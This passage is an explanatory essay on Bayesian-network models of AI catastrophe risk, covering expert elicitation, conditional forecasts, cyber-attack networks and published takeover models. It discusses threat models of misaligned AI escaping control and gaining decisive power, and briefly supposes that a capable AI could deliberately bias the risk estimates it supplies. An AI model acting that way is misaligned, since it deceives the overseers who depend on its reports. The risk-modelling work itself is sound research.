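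Suppose alignment difficulty has three times the weight of takeoff speed. With a fast takeoff and easy alignment, the average position is (5/6 + 3 × 1/6) ÷ 4 = 1/3. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 21% of it lies above 0.5, so the premise has a probability of 21%. With a slow takeoff and hard alignment the same calculation gives 79%, and with a fast takeoff and hard alignment it gives 94%. Two weights and a standard deviation have replaced nine probabilities. (This version uses midpoints for simplicity, while software usually samples several points from each state's share of the scale.)

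The modeller assumes that the states are evenly spaced and that moving one parent by one step shifts the average by the same amount whatever states the other parents are in. In the basic version, a premise also has a probability of exactly 50% whenever every parent is in its middle state. That is far too high for many steps towards a catastrophe, so the modeller may have to move the cutoff.

### Questioning an expert

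To fill in a table directly, an interviewer first asks an expert how likely the premise is overall and sets the answer aside. The interviewer then asks how likely the premise would be if the driver were in a particular state ("suppose we knew that alignment was hard"), and repeats the question for each of the other states. The expert, or someone better placed to judge, also estimates the probability of each state, using evidence like that in the previous section.

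For each row, SaferAI's experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's general approach, this four-step format reduces overconfidence.

Estimates depend heavily on how the condition is worded. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the questions from SaferAI's ransomware study to panels of language models playing experts. One question was about the size of the ransom when the victim pays. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz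 stated the condition explicitly, one panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. The other panel's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest level. People could easily misread "how likely is disempowerment if misaligned systems seek power?" in the same way.

Once the expert has answered, the interviewer can check the answers against one another. The overall probability must equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probabilities of the driver's states. Suppose an expert gives premise 4 an overall probability of 0.6, then says 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is hard. These answers imply

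0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

so at least one of them has to change. The expert could lower the overall figure to 0.44, raise the probability that alignment is hard to 67%, or raise the figure for the easy world to about 0.47. Raising the figure for the hard world wouldn't be enough, because even certainty there would bring the average only to 0.52. The interviewer shouldn't choose for the expert, since the right repair depends on how the mistake arose. An expert who was picturing a hard world when giving the overall figure should lower it. One who can describe how reckless developers might cause a disaster even if alignment is easy should probably raise the 0.2.

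The weights for later premises have to account for the earlier ones. When checking premise 5, the interviewer needs the probability that alignment is hard given that premise 4 is true, which is higher than the original 40%.

An expert can pass this check and still give bad numbers. Probabilities of 0.5 in the hard world and 0.4 in the easy one also average to 0.44, but so small a gap creates almost no dependence between premises. The interviewer can test the gap by asking how likely it is that alignment was hard if premise 4 turned out to be true. The expert's answer should be about 73% if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but about 45% if they are 0.5 and 0.4.

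### Conditioning on events that people can observe

Some forecasters prefer to condition on publicly observable events rather than on alignment difficulty, which is hard to pin down. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this at the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network whose variables are future events, all leading to one final question. Theirs was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000, by 2100.

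The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and gave a selection to eight superforecasters and 11 experts, who estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how much each forecaster expected to learn about extinction from the answer to each question. By the superforecasters' estimates, the new questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

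Averages over so few people can mislead, however. The top-ranked event for 2030 was AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving around or using their money. On average, the superforecasters thought this would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. But one of them raised the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven on average left it unchanged.

The survey software also checked the answers, but less strictly than the weighted average does. It asked forecasters to revise only if their probability of extinction was no higher than the probability of the event times the probability of extinction given the event. The inconsistent expert above would have passed, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The survey never asked for the probability of extinction if the event didn't happen, so the software couldn't apply the stricter check.

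In a much stricter follow-up survey, seven superforecasters considered four events, which can happen or not in 16 combinations. They gave a probability for each combination and a probability of extinction given that combination. The researchers required the 16 probabilities to add up to 100% and showed each forecaster the overall risk that their answers implied. In their answers, the average risk was 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

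The group's average risk was 0.94% in this survey, compared with 0.25% in the first. Two forecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the increase may have come from events in the intervening months or from the exercise of thinking through the combinations. If it was the exercise, an expert's initial overall estimate may be the least reliable of their answers, and a modeller shouldn't automatically adjust the conditional estimates to fit it.

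Because the researchers had a probability for every combination of the four events, they didn't have to treat the events as independent. But the tree has no parent node to explain why the events might occur together, and the interviewers didn't require its arrows to be causal. One question shows the difficulty of using events in place of drivers. The question was whether 2070 would arrive without any AI that was both highly capable across many subjects and, by several measures, aligned. The experts thought this would multiply the risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters thought it would multiply the risk by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken it as a sign that nobody had built such capable AI. The event is evidence both that alignment is hard, which raises the risk, and that timelines are long, which lowers it. A network with a node for each would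 represent these effects separately.

Nobody yet knows how accurate the conditional forecasts are, because the first questions resolve in 2030. The institute has invited the public to forecast the extinction question together with the four events in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that closes in 2100.

### AI capability as a shared parent

SaferAI's networks have something closer to a driver in AI capability, which Murray and colleagues measure by the hardest task that an AI system can complete on a test of hacking skills. They make it a parent of every step in an attack, as well as of the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do. Murray and colleagues note that this shared parent helps to explain why success in different steps is correlated.

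The capability node can't explain all of the dependence between steps. Calculating the risk from a particular level of AI fixes that node, and a parent whose state is known no longer makes its children dependent. Steps may still succeed or fail together because some victims have weaker defences than others, and the networks have no node for this variation. Instead, the experts give each step's probability on the condition that the previous step succeeded.

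Conditioning each step only on the one before is exact if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have. Murray and colleagues argue that it is enough for every step to be necessary to the attack as a whole, but it isn't. All three premises are necessary in the example with one driver, yet this method gives 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.23 instead of the correct 0.26. Where either of two techniques would be enough for a step, the networks treat them as independent, so two techniques that each work half the time give a 75% chance of success. If both work with probability 0.8 against weak defences and 0.2 against strong ones, and the two kinds of defence are equally common, each still works half the time overall, but the chance of success is only 66%.

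The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for the ransomware model. The study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and then revise their answers. One expert's value for attacks using AI was a third of the value supplied for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the supplied value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. In the models, AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

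*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. Companies' current thresholds often depend on vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to attackers. With a network, the threshold could be a probability of harm, and a company or regulator would update its estimate of that probability as test results and incident reports came in. The white paper illustrates this with phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

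The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues contrasts this proposal with SaferAI's, which breaks individual attacks into steps. The proposed network represents a wider system of interdependent variables, including defences and safeguards. It could therefore include shared causes such as the strength of a victim's defences, but this would require larger tables and more numbers for experts to guess. The white paper offers a way to develop thresholds but doesn't settle on one. The network's accuracy will be hard to establish because, as the workshop paper points out, modellers can't test predictions against catastrophes that haven't happened. They can still test parts of a model, or see whether its result changes much when they vary an uncertain input.

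### Language models as experts and as readers

Murray and colleagues had the resources to consult human experts for only one of their nine scenarios, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the others. They gave it five invented professional backgrounds to imitate. On the ransomware model, where they had both sets of estimates, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk implied by its estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. It also sometimes estimated a smaller effect from AI when told that the AI could complete a harder task, which was inconsistent because it had been instructed to assume that such an AI could do all the easier tasks too.

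To measure accuracy rather than agreement with people, Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid the score of one AI system on a hacking test, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other systems' scores, and asked for the missing one. Across three tests, predictions by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were wrong by about five percentage points on average. The ranges the simulated experts considered plausible were much too narrow, and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

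These results are encouraging for tables whose rows resemble known cases, but they are weaker evidence about a row such as "fast takeoff, hard alignment, no warning shots", which is unlike any known case. In one test, the errors were largest when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see. Newer models may do better, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose dangers they are meant to measure. A more capable system might be better able to bias them on purpose.

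Language models can also extract the probabilities from a written argument. Valentin Meyer's *AMTAIR*, short for Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling, does this in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the text and lists the variables and the arrows between them. A person can inspect and correct this list. Software then generates a question for every row of every probability table. In the second stage, the language model answers these questions using the author's stated figures or phrases such as "more probable than not". Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's report and got a network with 23 variables and 29 arrows.

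AMTAIR can represent shared causes, and its instructions to the language model cover how to write down one cause with several effects. The Carlsmith network has 29 arrows leaving 23 variables, so at least one variable must have two or more effects. But the instructions also require the model to reproduce the author's picture of the world without improving it. A shared cause that the author never mentions may therefore be missing from the network, even if it affects half the premises.

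The numbers are a bigger problem, because authors rarely give enough of them. For example, Carlsmith gives no probability for premise 4 if premise 3 is false. Meyer fills such gaps by assuming as little as possible, which means 50% for a true-or-false variable with no other information. Premise 4 would then have an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 56%, compared with 32% if we use the 10% invented in the first section. The 50% default also weakens the link between the two premises, because it is much closer to 65% than 10% is. In the second stage, the language model is instructed to estimate the probabilities, so some figures in a finished network may be the model's estimates and not the author's.

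Meyer leaves comprehensive validation to future work and says that repeated runs on the same text may produce slightly different networks. Even his small example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, fails the weighted-average check. It gives rain a probability of 20%, and the sprinkler a 1% chance of running if it rains and 40% if it doesn't. The sprinkler should therefore run 32.2% of the time, but the example lists 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for the wet grass. The two figures seem to be swapped. A Bayesian network can recalculate both from the conditional probabilities, so this mistake need not affect its results, but a similar error in a conditional probability would.

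## A worked network with three drivers

The network in this section combines all three drivers with a short argument for catastrophe. Every input is invented, so the results illustrate the method and say nothing about how large the risk really is. The argument has three premises:

- **A**: by the end of 2035, someone builds AI able to cause a catastrophe.
- **M**: given A, someone deploys a misaligned system.
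- **C**: given M, people fail to correct the problem and lose control for good.

A catastrophe happens if all three are true. Each driver has two states. Timelines are short if the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for fully automated coding, arrives before 2028, and long otherwise. Takeoff is fast if superintelligence follows within a year. Alignment is hard if it would take the alignment researchers of 2026 more than a decade.

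Short timelines have probability 0.5. A fast takeoff has probability 0.5 if timelines are short and 0.2 if they are long, so its overall probability is 0.35. Alignment is hard with probability 0.4, regardless of timelines. Premise A has probability 0.95 if timelines are short and 0.4 if they are long. The premise isn't certain even with short timelines, because coding ability alone isn't enough.

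The other two premises depend on alignment difficulty and one further driver each:

| Alignment | M, short timelines | M, long timelines | C, fast takeoff | C, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Short timelines make M more likely and a fast takeoff makes C more likely, since both leave people less time. The diagram therefore has arrows from timelines to takeoff speed, A and M; from difficulty to M and C; and from takeoff speed to C. It also has arrows from A to M and from M to C, since each premise requires the one before it. An arrow from takeoff speed to A would be reasonable, because a fast takeoff helps AI reach dangerous abilities before the deadline, but leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short, with 14 numbers for the whole network.

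### From 8.1% to 11.8%

Consider first a forecaster who knows all 14 numbers but judges each premise using the drivers' starting probabilities. Premise A gets 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.675. Premise M averages 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, so it gets 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. With a 0.35 chance of a fast takeoff, premise C averages 0.44 if alignment is hard and 0.205 if it is easy, which comes to 0.299. The product is

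0.675 × 0.40 × 0.299 = 8.1%

This forecaster remembers that M assumes A and that C assumes M, but does not consider what A and M imply about timelines, takeoff and alignment. A correct calculation would update the probabilities of these three drivers after each premise.

If A is true, short timelines become more likely. Their probability rises from 0.5 to 0.475 ÷ 0.675, or about 0.70. The probability that alignment is hard stays at 0.40, since difficulty has no effect on A. With these weights, M has a probability of about 0.741 if alignment is hard and 0.241 if it is easy, and overall

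0.4 × 0.741 + 0.6 × 0.241 = 0.441

If M is true as well, the probability that alignment is hard jumps to 0.4 × 0.741 ÷ 0.441, or 0.67. Fast takeoff has also become more likely, because it tends to accompany short timelines. To judge C, the forecaster needs the probability of each combination of difficulty and speed, given A and M. These are 0.29 for hard and fast, 0.38 for hard and slow, 0.15 for easy and fast, and 0.18 for easy and slow. Premise C then has probability

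0.29 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.395

The probability of a catastrophe is 0.675 × 0.441 × 0.395 = 11.8%, almost half as high again as the first answer.

| Premises known to be true | Short timelines | Fast takeoff | Hard alignment | Probability of the next premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | A: 0.675 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.40 | M: 0.441 |
| A and M | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.67 | C: 0.395 |
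| A, M and C | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.80 | |

Most of the adjustment comes from the last premise, C. Timelines alone raise the probability of M from 0.40 to 0.441. Updating only the belief about difficulty would raise the probability of C from 0.299 to 0.363, and updating only the belief about takeoff speed would raise it to 0.329. A forecaster with time for only one judgement should therefore reconsider how likely correction is to fail after someone has deployed a misaligned system.

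### The eight possible worlds

Three drivers with two states each make eight possible worlds, and the mixture formula from the second section gives the same total more directly.

| Timelines | Takeoff | Alignment | Probability of this world | Risk of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fast | Hard | 10% | 53.2% | 5.32% |
| Short | Slow | Hard | 10% | 22.8% | 2.28% |
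| Short | Fast | Easy | 15% | 11.4% | 1.71% |
| Short | Slow | Easy | 15% | 2.85% | 0.43% |
| Long | Fast | Hard | 4% | 16.8% | 0.67% |
| Long | Slow | Hard | 16% | 7.2% | 1.15% |
| Long | Fast | Easy | 6% | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| Long | Slow | Easy | 24% | 0.4% | 0.10% |

The contributions add up to a total risk of 11.8%. The first world has only a 10% probability but accounts for 45% of the risk. The most likely world, with long timelines, slow takeoff and easy alignment, accounts for less than 1%.

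This matters because people often reason about uncertain questions by imagining particular stories. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) reports that many people asked to think aloud while working on such problems built one or a few complete scenarios that fitted the evidence and compared how likely they were. This method is exact if someone considers every scenario, and the few most probable ones often give a good approximation, but Henrion and Druzdzel warn that leaving out a likely scenario can cause severe bias. When the outcome is rare and terrible, even correctly choosing the likeliest scenario misleads. Someone who pictured only the most probable of the eight worlds would put the risk at 0.4%, about a thirtieth of the true figure.

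### What we learn from observing a driver

If researchers established that alignment is hard, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 11.8% to 23.6%. If they established that it is easy, the risk would fall to 3.9%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the probabilities that alignment is hard (0.4) and easy (0.6), must equal the original 11.8%.

Learning the timelines would change the estimate by nearly as much, to 19.5% if they are short and 4.0% if they are long. Timelines have a large effect because they influence A, M and takeoff speed. Long timelines may only postpone the danger when they lower the probability of A. A model with a later deadline would give A a higher probability under long timelines, which would bring the two estimates closer together.

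Observing takeoff speed would move the risk to 22.3% if takeoff is fast and 6.1% if it is slow. Forecasters will probably not learn the three states in order of importance. They will learn timelines, as defined here, in 2028 and takeoff speed during the takeoff itself, but they may remain uncertain about difficulty even after a disaster.

### Explaining away

Timelines and difficulty start out independent, so learning that the Automated Coder arrived early doesn't change the probability that alignment is hard. They become dependent once we learn that A and M are true. The probability that alignment is hard is then 0.67. It rises to 0.80 if we also learn that timelines were long, and falls to 0.64 if we learn they were short.

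This is a numerical example of the common effect described in the first section. If developers deployed a misaligned system despite having plenty of time, difficulty is a more likely explanation than if they had rushed, because a rush would partly account for the deployment. Pearl called this pattern "explaining away".

We can check the figures using the table for M. With long timelines, M is six times as likely if alignment is hard (0.6 against 0.1). The odds that alignment is hard start at 2 to 3, so they become 12 to 3, which is a probability of 0.80. With short timelines, M is only 2.67 times as likely if alignment is hard (0.8 against 0.3), and the same calculation gives 0.64.

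People find this kind of inference fairly natural. In one of Henrion and Druzdzel's problems, a man starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be catching a cold or having an allergic reaction to a cat. Small paw prints on the furniture make a cat more likely and a cold less so. Then he hears a small dog barking next door. The dog would account for the paw prints, so the cat becomes less likely and the cold more likely again. Most participants got the direction of each change right. They rarely put numbers on the changes, though, and a forecaster can't work out from direction alone whether a belief should fall to 0.64 or to 0.3.

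Henrion and Druzdzel proved that two causes of one effect explain each other away in this way exactly when one product of probabilities is smaller than another. The first product is the probability of the effect when both causes are present times its probability when neither is. The second is the probability of the effect when only the first cause is present times its probability when only the second is. For M the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so explaining away applies.

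If the first product is larger, evidence for one cause is also evidence for the other. Their example is smoke, which suggests a fire. A fire needs both fuel and a spark, so finding fuel makes a spark more likely. A modeller might think that misaligned deployment works the same way, because rushed developers can still cope with easy alignment and patient ones can usually cope with hard alignment. The table for M might then give probabilities of 0.8 for hard alignment and short timelines, 0.2 for hard and long, 0.2 for easy and short, and 0.1 for easy and long. After a misaligned deployment, the probability that alignment is hard would then be 0.73 if timelines were short and 0.57 if they were long. Two modellers who agree that both drivers make M more likely could therefore see the same deployment, learn that it was rushed, and update in opposite directions on whether alignment is hard.

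In the original network, explaining away makes almost no difference to the total risk. A forecaster who updated difficulty and takeoff speed separately, and then treated them as independent, would give C a probability of 0.396 instead of 0.395. Explaining away has more effect on what people conclude after an accident. If all three premises came true, the probability that alignment was hard would be 0.80, rising to 0.87 if takeoff had been slow and falling to 0.77 if it had been fast.

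### Seeing and doing

Observing that takeoff is slow lowers the risk in this network to 6.1%. If a government slowed takeoff down, the risk would be 7.0%, so the 6.1% figure overstates how much that policy would help.

The two figures differ because slow takeoff is partly a sign of long timelines. Once we observe that takeoff is slow, the probability of short timelines drops from 0.5 to 0.38. If a policy makes takeoff slow, we learn nothing about timelines, and short ones keep their probability of 0.5. The risk with a slow takeoff is 10.8% under short timelines and 3.1% under long ones, so:

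Observed: 0.38 × 10.8% + 0.62 × 3.1% ≈ 6.1%

Caused by policy: 0.5 × 10.8% + 0.5 × 3.1% ≈ 7.0%

Pearl describes this as the difference between seeing and doing, and illustrates it with a garden sprinkler that people use more in some seasons than in others. The sprinkler wets the pavement whether someone finds it running or turns it on themselves, but only the person who finds it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained. Turning it on isn't evidence of either, because that action doesn't depend on the weather.

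Galles and Pearl (1995), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, write the action as do(X = x), meaning that something outside the system forces the variable X to take the value x. To calculate its effects, the modeller deletes every arrow into X, fixes X at x, and leaves the other tables unchanged. The term for X given its parents then drops out of the product that gives the probability of each complete set of states. For a policy that slows takeoff, the modeller cuts the arrow from timelines to takeoff speed and uses the "slow" column of the table for C in every world.

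| Takeoff | Risk if we observe it | Risk if a policy causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Slow | 6.1% | 7.0% |

The rows differ by 16.2 percentage points for seeing but only 10.9 for doing, so about a third of the apparent benefit of slow takeoff comes from the long timelines that tend to go with it. The policy lowers the risk from 11.8% to 7.0%, a large reduction but smaller than the observed figures suggest.

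Setting a driver with no parents to a value gives the same risk as observing that value, because there is no incoming arrow to cut. Forcing timelines to be long would therefore lower the risk to 4.0%, just as observing long timelines does. This result assumes that the enforced delay also makes a fast takeoff less likely, as a natural delay does in this network. If companies kept accumulating chips during the delay, so that the chance of a fast takeoff stayed at 0.5, the risk would be 5.4%.

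### Why correlations can't replace the arrows

Knowing the probability of every combination of drivers and premises isn't enough to tell whether the policy would bring the risk to 7.0%. Pearl gives a theorem that two diagrams can represent the same probabilities, even if some of their arrows point in different directions, as long as they connect the same variables and the same pairs of unconnected parents share a child. Reversing the arrow between timelines and takeoff speed meets both conditions, so all the probabilities can stay the same. But slowing takeoff would then also lengthen timelines, and the risk under the policy would be 6.1%.

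This problem is general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, no amount of observing the system is enough to determine the effects of every intervention.

The modeller has to get knowledge about causes from elsewhere. Here, takeoff starts when the Automated Coder arrives, so takeoff speed can't affect the arrival date. Takeoff speed and the arrival date could still have a common cause, such as how strongly AI speeds up AI research. If that cause affected the premises only through timelines and takeoff speed, the policy figure would remain 7.0%, because slowing takeoff would not change timelines.

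A hidden cause that affects a premise directly is a bigger problem. Suppose that competent governments are better both at slowing takeoff and at shutting down dangerous systems. An expert who says that correction fails 30% of the time when alignment is hard and takeoff is slow may be picturing a world with such a government. The government's competence would then explain part of the low figure, and slowing takeoff would help less in a country without a competent government. Galles and Pearl warn that the effect of an action may be impossible to work out if a parent of the variable being changed is unobserved.

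Interviewers usually ask how likely a premise would be if we observed that takeoff was slow. If the model is meant to guide policy, they should also ask how likely the premise would be if a law had slowed takeoff in a world that was otherwise heading for a fast one. If the answers differ, that suggests the expert has another shared cause in mind, which the modeller can add to the diagram.

### Slowing takeoff by policy

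The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes several concrete ways governments could do this. In one, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. In another, they could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project models the first proposal as starting when companies reach the Automated Coder, so in this network it would change takeoff speed but not timelines.

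The project reports high uncertainty about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. As an example, it supposes that a full-speed takeoff would take 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that rules based on regular risk assessments could reduce that chance to about 40%. The two figures describe the effect of an intervention, since they compare the same situation with and without regulation. Nobody could estimate the 40% figure from the risk of naturally slow takeoffs. The rules would also change more than speed, because they would give companies reason to choose safer designs.

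A real policy is also messier than the intervention in the diagram. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger from advanced AI into a part that builds up each month a model of a given ability exists and a part that comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the models safer. For example, a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over one year and 21% over two.

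How much the extra time helps depends on how productive safety research is. Gan points out that nobody has measured this in terms of risk, and his scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. In it, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the monthly danger about every 2.9 months. Even if research were considerably less productive than that, a company that did this first and then resumed development at its original pace could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. An equally long pause in which the company only served customers would produce no safety knowledge.

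In the three-driver network, slowing takeoff by policy lowers the risk from 11.8% to 7.0%. The policy's side effects would cancel this benefit if the extra months of exposure made correction about 1.7 times as likely to fail as in a naturally slow takeoff, raising the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 in the "slow" column to about 0.51 and 0.17. A modeller who instead expects the policy to produce useful safety research should lower the probabilities for C, and perhaps those for M.

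Timing matters even more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let a government body require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress had passed the bill as soon as it appeared, in December 2026, those measures would have started in mid-2028, after the Automated Coder had arrived in every world with short timelines.

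Suppose such a law comes too late to affect takeoff if timelines are short, but makes takeoff slow if they are long. The risk under short timelines stays at 19.5%, and the risk under long timelines falls from 4.0% to 3.1%. The average risk is then 11.3%, barely below the 11.8% without the law. A policy that was ready in time for short timelines but did nothing under long ones would lower the average risk to 7.4%.

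## Published models and how they treat shared causes

Researchers who model the real argument about AI catastrophe have found it much easier to show which variables affect which than to estimate the conditional probabilities. The largest diagrams have no published probabilities, and the most detailed network with published probabilities leaves out takeoff speed.

### Cottier and Shah's map

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew the main disputes about AI risk as boxes joined by arrows. Most boxes contain a question, and the arrows show which answers favour which other claims, scenarios and approaches to safety research. Cottier and Shah describe the arrows as flows of evidence or soft relations and attach no probabilities.

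Two boxes represent takeoff speed. The first represents whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant mental task. The second represents whether they will jump suddenly after AGI. Either jump would leave people less opportunity to correct course, which weakens the case for fixing problems as they appear. The boxes are separate partly because a jump before AGI would probably come from a new algorithm or a large increase in scale, while a later one would probably come from AI improving itself.

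One box covers alignment difficulty directly, with the claim that alignment is much harder than improving AI capabilities or has little overlap with it. Other boxes cover parts of the problem, such as whether people need a much deeper understanding of intelligence to build aligned AI, whether small errors tend to correct themselves in a system that tries to help its overseer, and whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to anticipate. No box covers timelines. When a reader pointed this out, Cottier replied that the choice of scope reflected a mix of personal interest and importance.

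Adding probability tables also wouldn't be enough to turn the map into a Bayesian network. In 2021, another reader began copying it into belief-network software and found that some seemingly obvious arrows were missing. One of the map's authors had already explained that a different arrow was left out because the link was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out weak links is sensible in a drawing, but in a Bayesian network a missing arrow implies conditional independence. Anyone adding numbers would first have to check every pair of boxes that Cottier and Shah left unconnected.

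### MTAIR's qualitative model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to extend the map and eventually quantify it. Its model centres on high-level machine intelligence, the project's term for roughly human-level general AI. The model includes timelines and takeoff speed, and takeoff speed is a shared cause.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, one of the project's reports, defines takeoff speed as how fast the world economy grows once this AI has matured. Separate variables record whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether AI-driven feedback produces an intelligence explosion, and whether many projects have comparable AI. To show why all four variables are needed, the MTAIR team summarises the views of well-known forecasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump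 and a few dominant systems. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, yet thinks the economy could double every few weeks or months.

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* draws arrows from takeoff speed to three later parts of the model. Faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct misbehaviour. It also makes society more likely to become dependent on AI, and one project more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition.

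The team suggests a simple test for the last of these. A project has certainly won such an advantage if its lead lasts longer than the time it needs to grow to more than half of the world economy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project starts at 1% of world output and the rest of the world doesn't grow. The project's output has to grow 99-fold to match the rest of the world, which takes between six and seven doublings. A one-year lead is far too short if output doubles every year, but seven months are enough if it doubles every month. The team treats this as an upper limit on the lead required, because people have often taken over countries by political manipulation without first owning much.

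The model's worst outcome from a single project requires both a decisive advantage and misalignment. Faster takeoff makes each more likely, so they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The other catastrophes in the model, in which humanity gradually loses control to many AI systems, can happen only if nobody gains a decisive advantage. Faster takeoff makes that condition less likely to hold, but makes these catastrophes more likely when it does. A modeller who looked only at the total risk could miss how much takeoff speed changes the kind of catastrophe to expect.

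Takeoff speed also matters less if researchers work out how to align the AI before it exists. The team models this route separately from correcting problems later, and makes its success depend mainly on safety research. The AI counts as misaligned only if both routes fail.

The model represents alignment difficulty in several parts, including the success of different research programmes, whether AI systems accept correction, and whether training produces systems with goals of their own. This is more informative than a single node, but it can hide dependence between the parts. If two research programmes could fail for the same reason, such as an inability to detect deception, a modeller who later added numbers would need another parent node to represent that reason.

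The arrow from timelines points to the number of breakthroughs still needed. If AI is coming soon, few breakthroughs probably remain, so the last one is more likely to produce a sudden jump. The team acknowledges that this seems backwards, but explains that its arrows show probabilistic influence, not necessarily causation. The model is therefore suitable for updating on news, but it would need changes before it could be used to judge policies. For example, learning that AI is far off is evidence that many breakthroughs remain, but a law that delays AI doesn't increase the number needed.

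The plan to attach numbers didn't get far. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes the team's effort to make sure experts understood the terms in the same way before asking them for probabilities. Participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices. The team had tested this on its own members but not yet on outside experts. Aryeh Englander, a team member, wrote in an online comment that they hadn't yet got to much of the quantitative part. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents an initial software version that can include probability estimates. The 2023 workshop on Carlsmith's argument used the same program, Analytica, for a much smaller model, and AMTAIR later tried to automate the whole process.

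### Pilditch's network

Toby Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022) presents a complete Bayesian network for an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Pilditch specialises in modelling complex inference problems and says he isn't an expert on AI. He took inputs from Carlsmith and others where he could, and marked which of the remaining numbers were his own placeholders.

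The network has 11 true-or-false variables. Five have no parents:

| Variable | Meaning | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible build | There is enough affordable computing power for an AGI | 65% |
| Viable design | Someone has a design for an AGI able to plan, understand its situation and evade control | 65% |
| Opacity | The people deploying the AGI can't recognise its dangerous features | 50% |
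| Susceptible system | The AGI's surroundings give it enough levers to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |
| System blindness | The people deploying it don't understand those surroundings well enough to spot misuse or misalignment | 40% |

The other six depend on these five and on one another. Pilditch compares three of them to the elements of a murder case, with misaligned goals as the motive, escape from control as the opportunity, and sufficient power as the means.

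| Variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | 80% with system blindness and 60% without it, but zero without a viable design |
| Escape from control | The same |
| Sufficient power | 100% if the design is viable and the system is susceptible, otherwise zero |
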